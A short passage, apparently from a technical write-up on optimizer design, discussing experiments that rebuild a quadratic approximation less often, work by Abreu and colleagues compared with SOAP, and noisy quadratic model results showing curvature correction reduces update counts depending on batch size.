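| A fixed quadratic | Keep the number of inner steps the same but rebuild the quadratic less often | Fewer rebuilds hardly affect the final loss |

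Abreu and colleagues came close to running the last experiment when they trained on a fixed 3 billion tokens, because larger batches meant fewer rebuilds with about the same number of inner steps. Their comparison with SOAP at equal batch size covers part of the first experiment, but SOAP already corrects for some of the curvature.

Researchers would also have to combine these changes, because their effects aren't additive. In the noisy quadratic model, correcting the curvature cuts the number of updates by a factor of five at a batch size of 1 and by a factor of 6,700 at a batch size of 500,000.
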